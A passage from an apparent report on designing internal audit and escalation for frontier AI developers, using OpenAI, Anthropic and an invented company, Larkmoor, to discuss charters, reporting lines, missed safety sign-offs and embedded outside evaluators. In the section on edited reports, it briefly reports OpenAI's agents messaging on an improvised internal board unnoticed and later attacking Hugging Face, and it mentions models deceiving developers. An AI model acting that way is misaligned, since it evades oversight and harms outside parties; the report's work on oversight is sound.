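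If a finding concerns directors who sit on both boards, the auditor should be able to take it to Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the foundation's board. Even if those two cannot act for the foundation by themselves, they could press the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to withhold approval of the next release.

The foundation should also ask the company for one or two people to help the SSC follow up on audit findings. They should answer to the SSC's chair while they do this work, because staff will be a weak check on managers who still decide their promotions. A second full audit team would be premature while OpenAI is still hiring its first.

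There is a decent case for going further and putting the SSC in charge of all safety audits, because it can halt a release and Kolter and Christiano are probably better able to judge an evaluation than anyone on the company's board. But the SSC isn't known to control the company's records or the audit budget. It also probably shares members with the company's board, so changing committees would give the auditor less independence than it appears to.

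The company's unpublished contract with the SSC could change this verdict. If the contract lets the SSC inspect company records and block the dismissal of the chief audit executive, the SSC could share the board's role for safety audits, provided it and the Audit and Risk Committee also agreed on a budget. It would matter even more if the Audit and Risk Committee were confirmed not to exist, because OpenAI would have to create it before setting up any other part of this design. Until it did, internal audit could report to the company's full board.

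If most of the foundation's directors no longer sat on the company's board, the auditor could appeal to the full foundation board with some confidence. A larger staff for the foundation would also be easier to justify.

### A design for Anthropic

Anthropic also has a safety committee, but it is inside the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the board has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members were then Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both apparently owe their seats to the trust. A split by subject is more workable here than at OpenAI because the committee belongs to the board that runs the company.

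A full split would still gain little, because Anthropic has so few independent directors that its audit committee will probably include Narasimhan or Liddell anyway. The audit committee should therefore control internal audit's plan and budget and decide whether to dismiss its head. The safety and risk committee should comment on the plan and receive every safety finding, so that the directors who follow safety would hear directly from the auditor if a team skipped a sign-off.

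The trustees should receive the annual audit plan and a regular summary of serious findings that shows which ones the directors have left unresolved. They should hear immediately if someone tries to dismiss the chief audit executive or refuses to give the auditors records, or if a finding concerns a director or founder. Otherwise, they can ask for the full report when the summary worries them. Sending them every report would take up their time without giving them more power to respond.

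Some obvious internal routes for a complaint lead back to management. KSL reports that Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. That committee should therefore not handle disputes about the auditor's independence. Reed Hastings, who was the lead independent director in October, would be a better recipient for a complaint about the audit committee, unless he sits on it.

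Mowshowitz believes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Even if he is right, a summary takes little effort to write, and the trustees can use it when they next fill a board seat. If the trust lost its powers altogether, the auditor would keep the same budget and committee.

Anthropic has planned for some of these changes. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if someone not bound by its mission obtained the trust's special stock. But an information right attached to that stock could pass to the new owner, so the right should belong to whoever is serving as a trustee and end if the trust loses its role.

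Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which might give the auditor a more stable committee to report to. But if the trust could replace its directors only when their terms ended, removing a committee that ignored audit reports would take longer, and the auditor would need stronger protection inside the company in the meantime.

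The trust agreement is the document most likely to change the conclusion for Anthropic. If it lets the trustees inspect company records or hire advisers at the company's expense, they could have an outside specialist retest a few audit findings each year. If it lets them delay releases, the conclusion would change more, because they would need serious safety findings as quickly as the SSC does.

Adding one or two trustees who are specialists and could judge an evaluation would also give the trust good reason to ask for full audit reports instead of summaries. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of the four trustees identified as of October was mainly known for it.

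## Writing the charter, the escalation rules and the reporting calendar

A developer that has chosen a reporting design must then write it into internal audit's charter. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Model Internal Audit Charter Tool and User Guide* (2024) provides one template for general use and one for public bodies. The general template assumes a single board, so a developer with a nonprofit or a trust above it has to add its own clauses.

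An invented developer, Larkmoor, can show what those clauses might look like. Larkmoor is a Nasdaq-listed public benefit corporation with seven directors. A nonprofit, the Larkmoor Foundation, appoints them and has its own eight-member board. Six people, including the chief executive, sit on both boards. The one director who sits only on the company's board chairs its audit committee. The foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, consists of the two members who sit only on the foundation's board and one who sits on both. Internal audit reports functionally to the company's audit committee, and the safety committee has rights to information and escalation.

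Larkmoor has 15 internal auditors. After holidays, training and administration, each has 1,400 hours a year for audits, which makes 21,000 hours in all. Finance audits take 60% of that time (12,600 hours), security audits 25% (5,250) and safety audits 15% (3,150).

### The charter, clause by clause

Larkmoor uses the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]* as its template and must first decide which organization to name. The charter names the company and its subsidiaries but not the foundation, whose own accountants audit its books. The one exception is that internal audit may check whether the company keeps its promises to the foundation, such as giving the safety committee its papers on time. Larkmoor also replaces "the board" throughout the template with "the audit committee of Larkmoor PBC".

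The template gives auditors full access to all records and people "pertinent to" their work. A manager could argue for weeks over whether a model's evaluation logs are pertinent, so Larkmoor's charter is more specific:

> Internal audit may read, copy and test any record of how Larkmoor trains, evaluates, approves, releases or monitors a model, including records that outside evaluators hold. Only the audit committee may refuse or delay access, and it must give its reasons in writing.

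Gomez and colleagues list tests that depend on this kind of access. For example, an auditor can check whether the company released the same version of the model that its safety team evaluated by comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of the two. Few people need such access. In Gomez and colleagues' tiered scheme, generalist auditors read policies and governance papers, while technical evaluators examine model weights and attack logs in a room with no outside network and no way to export data. Larkmoor's safety hours pay for the equivalent of 2.25 auditors, so its second tier is three named people. If the company refuses even controlled access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Without that explanation, a foundation director could mistake a review of documents for a test of the model.

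The audit committee approves the plan and the budget, as in the template. The safety committee comments on the draft plan first and sees which audits the audit committee left out. The charter also bars managers from moving safety hours to other work unless the audit committee votes for it and tells the safety committee. Without this rule, a 25% overrun on the finance audits could use up all 3,150 safety hours.

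The template has the board approve the chief audit executive's pay, while the Standards call only for the board's input. Larkmoor keeps the approval requirement and adds that no bonus may depend on release dates or the share price.

Such verbs are easy to weaken. Wisconsin's agency for public employees' pensions has published a set of slides, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *The Essential Relationship Between the Board and the Internal Audit Function* (2024), in which its audit office lists what it needs from its board. The office asks the board to "provide input" on its budget, not to approve it, and doesn't ask for a say over its director's appointment or removal. A public agency may have legal reasons for this, but a company that copied the list would leave those powers with management. Larkmoor's clause on removal reads:

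> The chief executive may not dismiss, suspend, demote or reassign the chief audit executive. The audit committee may do so by a vote without managers present, after giving the foundation's safety committee ten days' notice and its reasons.

If the committee suspects serious misconduct, it may suspend the chief audit executive at once and notify the safety committee the same day. The foundation has ten days to question the reasons for a removal before it takes effect, but cannot veto it.

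The charter also lists who receives what. The Institute of Internal Auditors counts an agreed list like this as evidence that a company follows the Standards on board support.

| Document | Company's audit committee | Foundation's safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Audit plan | Approves it | Comments on the draft; sees which audits the plan leaves out |
| Finance reports | Full report | Nothing, unless a finding also affects safety |
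| Security reports | Full report | Summary; full report if model weights or evaluations are at risk |
| Safety reports | Full report | Full report, on the same day |
| Overdue repairs | Full list every quarter | Safety and security items every quarter |

Both committees also receive any correction. The Standards require the chief audit executive to send corrected information to everyone who received a report with a significant error, so internal audit has to track who receives each report.

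The template lets internal audit choose its own subjects but does not specify who may ask for an audit. At Larkmoor, any company director, the head of safety or the safety committee may request one. The chief audit executive answers within ten working days and adds refused requests to the list of audits left out of the plan.

Larkmoor repeats the foundation's rights in a contract with the foundation that neither side can change alone, so that the audit committee cannot delete those rights at the next charter review.

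### Escalation rules

Under the Standards, a chief audit executive who thinks management has accepted too much risk raises the concern with the manager responsible, then with senior management and then with the board. The Standards set no deadlines for these steps and leave the board to decide what happens next. Larkmoor's charter adds deadlines, counted in calendar days from when the chief audit executive confirms the facts, and a further step in case the audit committee does nothing.

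| Trigger | Who hears, and when | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| A finding implicates the chief executive | Audit committee's chair within 24 hours; safety committee's chair within 2 days if it concerns safety | After 7 days, the rest of the audit committee and the two directors who sit only on the foundation's board |
| The company breaches a published safety commitment | Chief executive the same day, unless implicated; both committee chairs within 2 days; written report to both committees within 14 days | The rule on an inactive audit committee applies |
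| Management accepts an excessive risk | Responsible manager, who has 5 days to respond; then the chief executive, who has another 5; then the audit committee, and the safety committee if it concerns safety | The rule on an inactive audit committee applies |
| The audit committee makes no written decision within 14 days of a report | Full company board and safety committee the next day | Within 14 more days, the safety committee votes on whether to hold the next release |
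| Someone blocks access or tries to remove the chief audit executive improperly | Both committee chairs the same day | After 2 days, the full company board and the safety committee |

The deadlines depend on how often Larkmoor releases models. It makes 20 releases a year, about one every 18 days, so a safety committee that waited for its next quarterly meeting would typically learn of a problem several releases late. A notice sent within two days is early enough to be useful but may contain mistakes, so the first notice is a single page of provisional facts, with no conclusion about who was to blame.

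When a finding implicates the chief executive, the audit committee's chair decides when to tell him. He still gets to respond before the report is final, but he cannot use the warning to delete messages or pressure witnesses. If a finding implicates the audit committee's chair, it goes to the safety committee's chair instead.

Managers can also accept a risk without saying so, by agreeing to a repair and then not making it. The Standards allow the chief audit executive to treat slow progress as acceptance. Larkmoor sets the limit for safety repairs at 30 days overdue. The chief audit executive then records the risk, why it is a concern, management's reason for not acting, the date of the discussion and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Recording the name may make managers less willing to accept a risk.

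Disagreeing with the auditor still counts as action by the audit committee. If the committee decides in writing that a missing sign-off does not need to be fixed, the safety committee receives the decision and can use its own powers, but the auditor cannot appeal further. Otherwise every lost argument would go to the foundation, and its directors would soon stop reading the appeals.

California law is another reason to report breaches quickly. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own safety framework, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Once an auditor has told executives that sign-offs are missing, the executives can hardly keep claiming in good faith that every release was signed off. The general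 counsel should therefore hear of a breach on the same day as the chief executive.

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a missing signature alone does not qualify. But an auditor looking into a missing signature might discover an incident that does. Larkmoor would then have 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Larkmoor's internal deadlines do not extend these legal ones.

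### Obstacles to sending reports upward

Because the charter covers only the company, the foundation is an outside party. The Standards require the chief audit executive to consult lawyers or senior management, as required, before releasing a final report outside the organisation. If every report needed this consultation, an executive could delay each one by replying slowly. Larkmoor's lawyers instead approved the categories in the table of recipients when the company adopted the charter. They have two working days to review anything unusual, and nobody implicated by a finding may take part in the review.

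Of the objections executives can raise, legal privilege is the easiest to misuse. A company can generally keep confidential communications with its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice from opponents in court, but it can lose that protection by sharing them with another organisation. An agreement that the two organisations share a legal interest may help, but its protection is uncertain if they later fall out. Larkmoor therefore writes two documents. The audit report contains the facts, such as which releases lacked a sign-off, and goes to the foundation. The lawyers' opinion on whether the company broke the law stays with the company. Telling a lawyer a fact does not make it privileged, so the general counsel may withhold legal advice but not the list of releases.

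After listing, news that a flagship model may be delayed could move Larkmoor's share price, and the foundation owns shares. The SEC's Regulation FD restricts what a listed company may tell shareholders who might trade on the information, but exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep it confidential. The foundation signs such an agreement and stops trading while it holds important unpublished findings. Stopping trading is a real constraint if the foundation sells shares to pay for grants. But because six directors sit on both boards, it needs these precautions even if internal audit never sends it anything.

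SB 53 has a rule for redacting trade secrets that is worth copying. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. Larkmoor applies the same rule to reports for the foundation. The safety committee rarely needs to know how a training technique works, but readers who know that information was removed can ask about it.

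The report can usually protect personal data by referring to "a vice-president in product" instead of naming a person, and by leaving out users' conversations. Evidence is harder to handle, because companies delete records to protect privacy. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which a company had purged the conversation logs its investigators needed, and they suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. Larkmoor lets its chief audit executive suspend deletion of records under audit, after checking with the privacy team.

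A finding about a security hole can help an attacker if it leaks before the repair. The safety committee therefore learns immediately what the hole puts at risk and when the repair is due, but not how to exploit it. A member who wants the technical details can read them in the controlled room the auditors use. After the repair, the committee gets the full report. Without that last step, managers could label an embarrassing report security-sensitive and keep it from the foundation permanently.

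### A year of reporting

The template uses the word "periodically" for most of its timetable. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide to the template advises companies to replace the word wherever they have chosen a specific frequency, and Larkmoor does so throughout.

| Months | Main safety audits | Company's audit committee | Foundation's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Cyber-capability evaluations (800 hours) | February: findings, annual results, internal audit's independence | March: safety findings and overdue repairs |
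| April to June | Release sign-offs (400 hours); safety classifiers (800 hours) | May: findings, first revision of the plan | June: safety findings, any audits dropped from the plan |
| July to September | Incident response (640 hours) | August: findings, second revision of the plan | September: safety findings, Larkmoor's yearly review of its safety framework |
| October to December | Follow-up of repairs (150 hours over the year) | November: chief audit executive's pay and performance, charter review; December: next year's plan and budget | Early December: safety findings, comments on the draft plan |

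The audits of evaluations, classifiers and incident response come from the sample plan of Gomez and colleagues. At eight hours a day, they take 2,240 of the 3,150 safety hours. The sign-off audit and follow-up take 550, which leaves 360 for surprises and requests. That is enough for one review in which two auditors work full-time for four weeks. A second serious incident in the same year would require dropping a planned audit or borrowing hours from finance.

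The audit plan changes during the year as the risks change. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. They consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for a frontier developer. The updates mostly require the chief audit executive's time.

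The chief audit executive meets the audit committee without managers present at each of its quarterly meetings. Each quarter the directors also receive any reports from the anonymous safety channel that SB 53 requires. Someone should notice at this point if, for example, three employees have complained about rushed evaluations and the audit plan doesn't cover evaluations until next year.

Every three months by default, Larkmoor must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It sends each summary after the quarterly audit report, so that whoever writes the summary can check it against the report.

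### Three missing sign-offs

Larkmoor's published framework promises a safety sign-off before every release. In April, an auditor compares the register of sign-offs with the deployment system's list of Larkmoor's 20 releases over the past year. Three releases have no sign-off. Because the auditor checked all 20, the 15% failure rate comes from a full count rather than a sample.

Day 0 is the day the chief audit executive confirms the gap. In two cases the product team believed that a small update needed no new sign-off. In the third, the head of safety was on leave and a vice-president told the team to go ahead. Nothing implicates the chief executive. The chief executive and the general counsel both learn of the gap that afternoon. The chief audit executive suspends deletion of the release logs.

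On day 2, both committee chairs receive the one-page notice. The safety committee's chair asks when the next release is due and is told day 10. On day 4, the committee decides that this release may go ahead only after the committee has seen the signature. The company makes the release on time with its sign-off, and nobody has had to halt anything.

The fingerprint results arrive on day 6. Two of the three unsigned models match the versions that the safety team evaluated. The third, which the vice-president approved, does not match because engineers changed it after the evaluation. The finding is now more serious than a missing signature because nobody has tested the model that customers are using.

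Managers get the draft on day 8 and reply on day 12. They agree to review all three models by day 28 and, by day 45, to install a lock that blocks any release without a signature. But the vice-president refuses to restrict the third model in the meantime, arguing that the change was minor. The chief audit executive treats the refusal as accepting an excessive risk and gives the vice-president five days to reconsider.

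The written report reaches both committees on day 14. It follows Gomez and colleagues' suggested layout for a finding, with a risk rating, the facts, their likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix. It also marks the dispute over the third model as unresolved. The vice-president has not changed position by day 17, so the chief audit executive goes to the chief executive, who sides with the vice-president on day 22. The dispute goes to the audit committee that day with a record of who accepted the risk and why.

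The audit committee must decide by day 28. At its regular meeting on day 26, it orders the company to return the third model to the last version the safety team evaluated until someone reviews the new one. The reviewers clear all three models by day 28, so the vice-president was right about the change. The committee was still right to restrict the model, because on day 26 nobody could have known that.

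The lock is in place on day 45, and on day 60 the auditors check whether it works. Larkmoor has made three releases since day 0, all with signatures, but this is weak evidence. If the old failure rate of 15% still applied and releases were independent, three signed releases in a row would happen about 61% of the time. It would take 19 in a row, nearly a year's worth, to bring that below 5%. The auditors therefore use a test environment to try releasing a dummy model without a signature. The system blocks the release, but allows it when they try again from the vice-president's account, which has emergency privileges.

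The finding stays open until engineers remove the exception and the auditors repeat both tests successfully on day 74. The chief audit executive then closes the finding and tells both committees.

If the audit committee had postponed its meeting and day 28 had passed without a decision on the same finding, the report would have gone to the full company board on day 29, and the safety committee would have learned that the deadline had passed. Those two bodies include all nine people on Larkmoor's two boards, so sending the report to the foundation's full board would not have reached anyone new. The last step in Larkmoor's rules is therefore a vote by the safety committee. By day 43, it would have had to decide whether to hold the next release until the company had dealt with the third model, provided enough of its members could take part. If it had voted to do nothing, the auditor would have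 had no one left to tell inside either organisation, but the charter leaves staff free to go to a regulator.

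## Checking whether the arrangement works

Larkmoor's arrangement could fail without anyone breaking a rule in its charter. The six directors who sit on both boards might judge their own decisions, or the auditors might spend the year on revenue systems. A director or trustee who wants to know whether the arrangement is working has to look at minutes, draft reports and time records.

### Shared directors who judge themselves

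Suppose Larkmoor's company board learns that a model was released without its safety sign-off and decides to do nothing. The auditor tells the foundation. Six of the foundation's eight directors took part in the company board's decision, so they should step aside, which leaves two. If the quorum (the number of directors who must take part for a decision to count) is a majority of the eight, or five, the foundation's board cannot act.

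Lowering the quorum doesn't help much. Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law generally lets bylaws reduce it to a third of the board, which at Larkmoor is still three people. A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation can set a lower quorum, but a general quorum of two would let two directors act for the foundation whenever the others were away. It would be safer to apply the lower number only when directors have stepped aside because of a conflict.

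Adding directors works, but the foundation would have to recruit five. With six shared directors, it would need seven who sit only on its own board, because a board of thirteen has a quorum of seven. Alternatively, three of the six shared directors could give up their company seats. Five of the eight directors would then be free to decide, provided all five attended.

Larkmoor's safety committee offers an easier remedy. Only one of its three members sits on the company's board, so if that person steps aside, the other two are still a majority and can hold back a release. The foundation should also let them hire a lawyer and question the company's directors. It has to delegate these powers in advance, since a board without a quorum cannot delegate anything. The foundation also needs a rule for when the two members disagree, such as delaying the release until they settle it. OpenAI's foundation,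 where nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board, would need something similar.

A reviewer can check the minutes for signs that this is going wrong by listing the company decisions that the foundation's board later examined and noting who left the room each time. If nobody ever did, the shared directors were probably judging their own decisions. It is also a bad sign if they did leave and the matter then disappeared from the agenda.

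Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when shared directors have had conflicting loyalties, what they decided, and whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer. The lawyer matters because without one, the two remaining directors at Larkmoor would have to ask the company's general counsel whether the company's board had behaved badly.

### Reports that managers edit and nobody reads

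Managers have a good reason to see draft audit reports, because auditors sometimes get facts wrong. But suppose Larkmoor's auditors rated eight safety findings as serious in draft and only three in the final reports. The managers may have produced evidence that justified all five changes. If so, the evidence should be in the audit file, and a reviewer can ask for it. If the file contains only an e-mail asking for a "more balanced" tone, management is editing what the foundation reads. The remedy is to keep every draft and give the safety committee a list of changed ratings, with the reasons.

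Comparing drafts cannot uncover a problem that nobody wrote up, so a reviewer also has to start from the engineers' own records and follow one event upwards. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board on 12 May 2026. One of OpenAI's teams noticed that month but did not understand what it meant, and in July agents attacked Hugging Face. A reviewer could record when the team's managers, the executives, the company's board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) each heard about the messages. A long gap doesn't prove that anyone hid the news. In this case, the delay may have started with people who didn't see why it was important, and better criteria for raising an alarm would help them more than a stricter rule against editing.

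A committee can also receive complete reports and not read them. One that received ten safety reports last year and never asked a question, requested a document or sent anything back is probably just filing them. A quick test is to ask a member to name one finding that management still hasn't fixed. Not For Private Gain, which found no sign of oversight staff at OpenAI's foundation, suggests that OpenAI publish specific figures for the money, staff and technology it gives the SSC, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. For Larkmoor, one part-time analyst who summarises each report and follows up on fixes might be enough.

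### Safety audits that never happen

Financial controls work is likely to crowd out safety audits gradually, without anyone deciding it should. The shift will show up in the time records but not in the audit plan. By the end of September, Larkmoor's auditors should have worked about 2,360 of the year's 3,150 safety hours. Suppose they have worked 1,260, while finance audits have run about 1,100 hours over. The safety specialists have evidently been testing payment systems. They would need 1,890 hours in the last quarter to complete the plan but have only about 790 available, so more than half of the remaining work won't get done.

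A reviewer should compare planned with actual hours every quarter, by subject and by person. The totals will look fine if the safety specialists spent hours recorded as "safety" checking whether policies had the right signatures. The simplest remedy is to pay an outside firm for the extra work when finance audits exceed their planned hours, so that they don't take time from safety audits.

### Losing the auditor, or the owner behind the auditor

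Managers at Larkmoor who want to remove the chief audit executive without giving the foundation ten days' notice can make the job unpleasant until the executive resigns. They might, for example, stop inviting the executive to meetings or leave two vacancies on the audit team unfilled.

Larkmoor should therefore treat a resignation like a removal. The chairs of the audit committee and the safety committee should each interview the person leaving, without managers present, and any leaving agreement should allow that person to talk to both committees and to regulators. Two departures in three years would deserve an explanation. So would an acting head who has served for nine months and needs the chief executive's goodwill to get the job permanently.

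A change in who controls the company is easier to see, but its effect on internal audit is easy to overlook. The warning sign is a board agenda that includes a new class of shares, a merger or a large sale of stock, but no paper on how it would affect the auditor's reporting line. Not For Private Gain notes in its review of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general that the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that reduces its special voting rights. If the chief audit executive received the same notice, they would have three weeks to work out which reports and appeals would stop. At Anthropic, where founders and employees may be able to override the trust together, any proposal to change the trust's powers should prompt the same analysis.

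### The test in November 2023

The six-member board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while it still depended heavily on management for information. Three of its members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were one short of a majority, so they needed an employee's vote to dismiss Altman, which Sutskever provided.

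The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Toner gave some in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while describing himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. She made her allegation about inaccurate accounts of safety processes in the same interview.

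Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and told the directors they were incapable of overseeing the company. Altman returned within days, Brockman came back as president, and Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo formed a new board.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. They found that the directors had the right to remove Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. They also found that the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry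 and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

Taylor later cited the review in reply to Toner. This is only a partial answer, because directors who dismiss someone over a loss of trust may also have received wrong information about safety. Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers assessed her examples.

After the review, Altman rejoined the board and three outside directors joined it. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict of interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and created more board committees, but its list of improvements did not include internal audit.

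An internal auditor could have settled some of the disputed facts easily. To find out who owned the Startup Fund, the auditor would have compared directors' declarations of interest with the fund's registration papers. The release of ChatGPT is a harder case because auditors do not monitor every launch, but an auditor might have noticed beforehand that no rule required managers to tell the board about releases, and recommended one.

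An audit would also have addressed two of WilmerHale's criticisms, because it is an inquiry and managers can reply to its findings. The directors could then have shown staff and investors a document instead of one sentence about candour.

An audit report probably would not have saved the directors' decision to remove Altman, because it could not have changed employees' loyalty to him or Microsoft's offer of jobs. A private meeting without any employees would also have left the auditor with only three directors, too few to act as a board. The most realistic benefit seems to be that better evidence might have led the directors to take a smaller step earlier, such as requiring Altman to disclose the fund and report every release.

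### Evaluators from outside

Late in 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine material that the company cannot publish, and that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. METR publishes its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the results, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

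These terms improve on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

The power to redact proved important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and list what was missing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne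 (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to say publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, helps monitor and debug training.

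| Evaluator | Who gets the results | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The public | Anything in the agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The public, in two reports | Confidential information; what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | The public | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
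| Transluce at OpenAI | The public; the SSC gets the complete version | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Confidential information |

Transluce's terms are the most useful for a foundation. The SSC receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. A foundation could ask for the same terms for its internal auditors. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports that Anthropic's trustees have had a say over the outside reviewers of risk reports since April 2026. The trustees could instead prefer reviewers who agree to brief them on whatever the company redacts.

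Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. The criticism about authority is the most serious, since an internal auditor at least has a board committee that can overrule managers. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. Such support might eventually make the evaluators' access harder to withdraw.

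OpenAI gives its assessors less access than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

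These evaluators can make judgements that few internal auditors can. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. An auditor with a background in security controls would struggle to assess that.

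But none of the evaluators is responsible for comparing the register of sign-offs with the list of releases. A team that studies whether models deceive their developers could spend four months at Larkmoor without learning that three releases had no signature. The team would also have left by the time the repairs were due, while internal audit would still be there. Internal audit can also check the outside channel. For example, Anthropic's auditors could sample METR's redacted passages, test whether each one fits an agreed category, and report the result to the audit committee and the trustees. Members of Parliament still couldn't read the passages, but someone who didn't make the redactions would have checked them.

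### What to request and what to ask

Directors have the strongest claim to these documents, because Delaware law lets them inspect company records for purposes related to their role. To see the documents, trustees need an information right, regulators a legal power, and outside reviewers a contract.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Internal audit's charter, and any contract that gives a foundation or trust its rights | Who can dismiss the chief audit executive, and who can delete the other body's rights |
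| Audit plan, rejected proposals and actual hours | Safety audits that someone postponed twice or replaced with finance work |
| Draft and final versions of several safety reports | Lower ratings with no new evidence in the file |
| Log of who received each report, and when | A second body that gets reports late, or only in summary |
| Minutes of both boards and their committees | Who stepped aside, what the others decided, and whether they had a quorum |
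| List of overdue repairs | The same manager accepting the same risk again and again |
| Papers on the last change of chief audit executive | A sudden departure, or an agreement that restricts what the person may say |
| Outside evaluators' contracts and unredacted reports | Findings that never reached the directors |
| Share terms and voting agreements | Events that would end the foundation's or trust's rights |

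The private meeting should exclude managers and the company's lawyers. A bad answer shows which document to read next, but it proves little by itself, since a new auditor may not know the answer yet.

| Question for the chief audit executive | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What did you want to audit this year and couldn't? | "The release process. It wasn't the right time." |
| When did a manager last ask you to change a finding? | "We agree the wording with them before we write anything down." |
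| Which records have you failed to get? | "We've stopped asking for the evaluation logs." |
| Whom would you call tonight about the chief executive? | "The general counsel would know how to handle it." |
| What does your bonus depend on? | "The same launch targets as everyone else's." |
| What has the foundation or trust asked you about your reports? | "Nothing so far, but I'm sure they read them." |
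| Who could still protect you if the foundation or trust lost its powers? | "I'd have to look that up." |

The previous chief audit executive is also worth calling, as is an engineer who recently dealt with the auditors. If the company's engineers have never heard of internal audit, the audit team probably isn't examining how the company releases its models.
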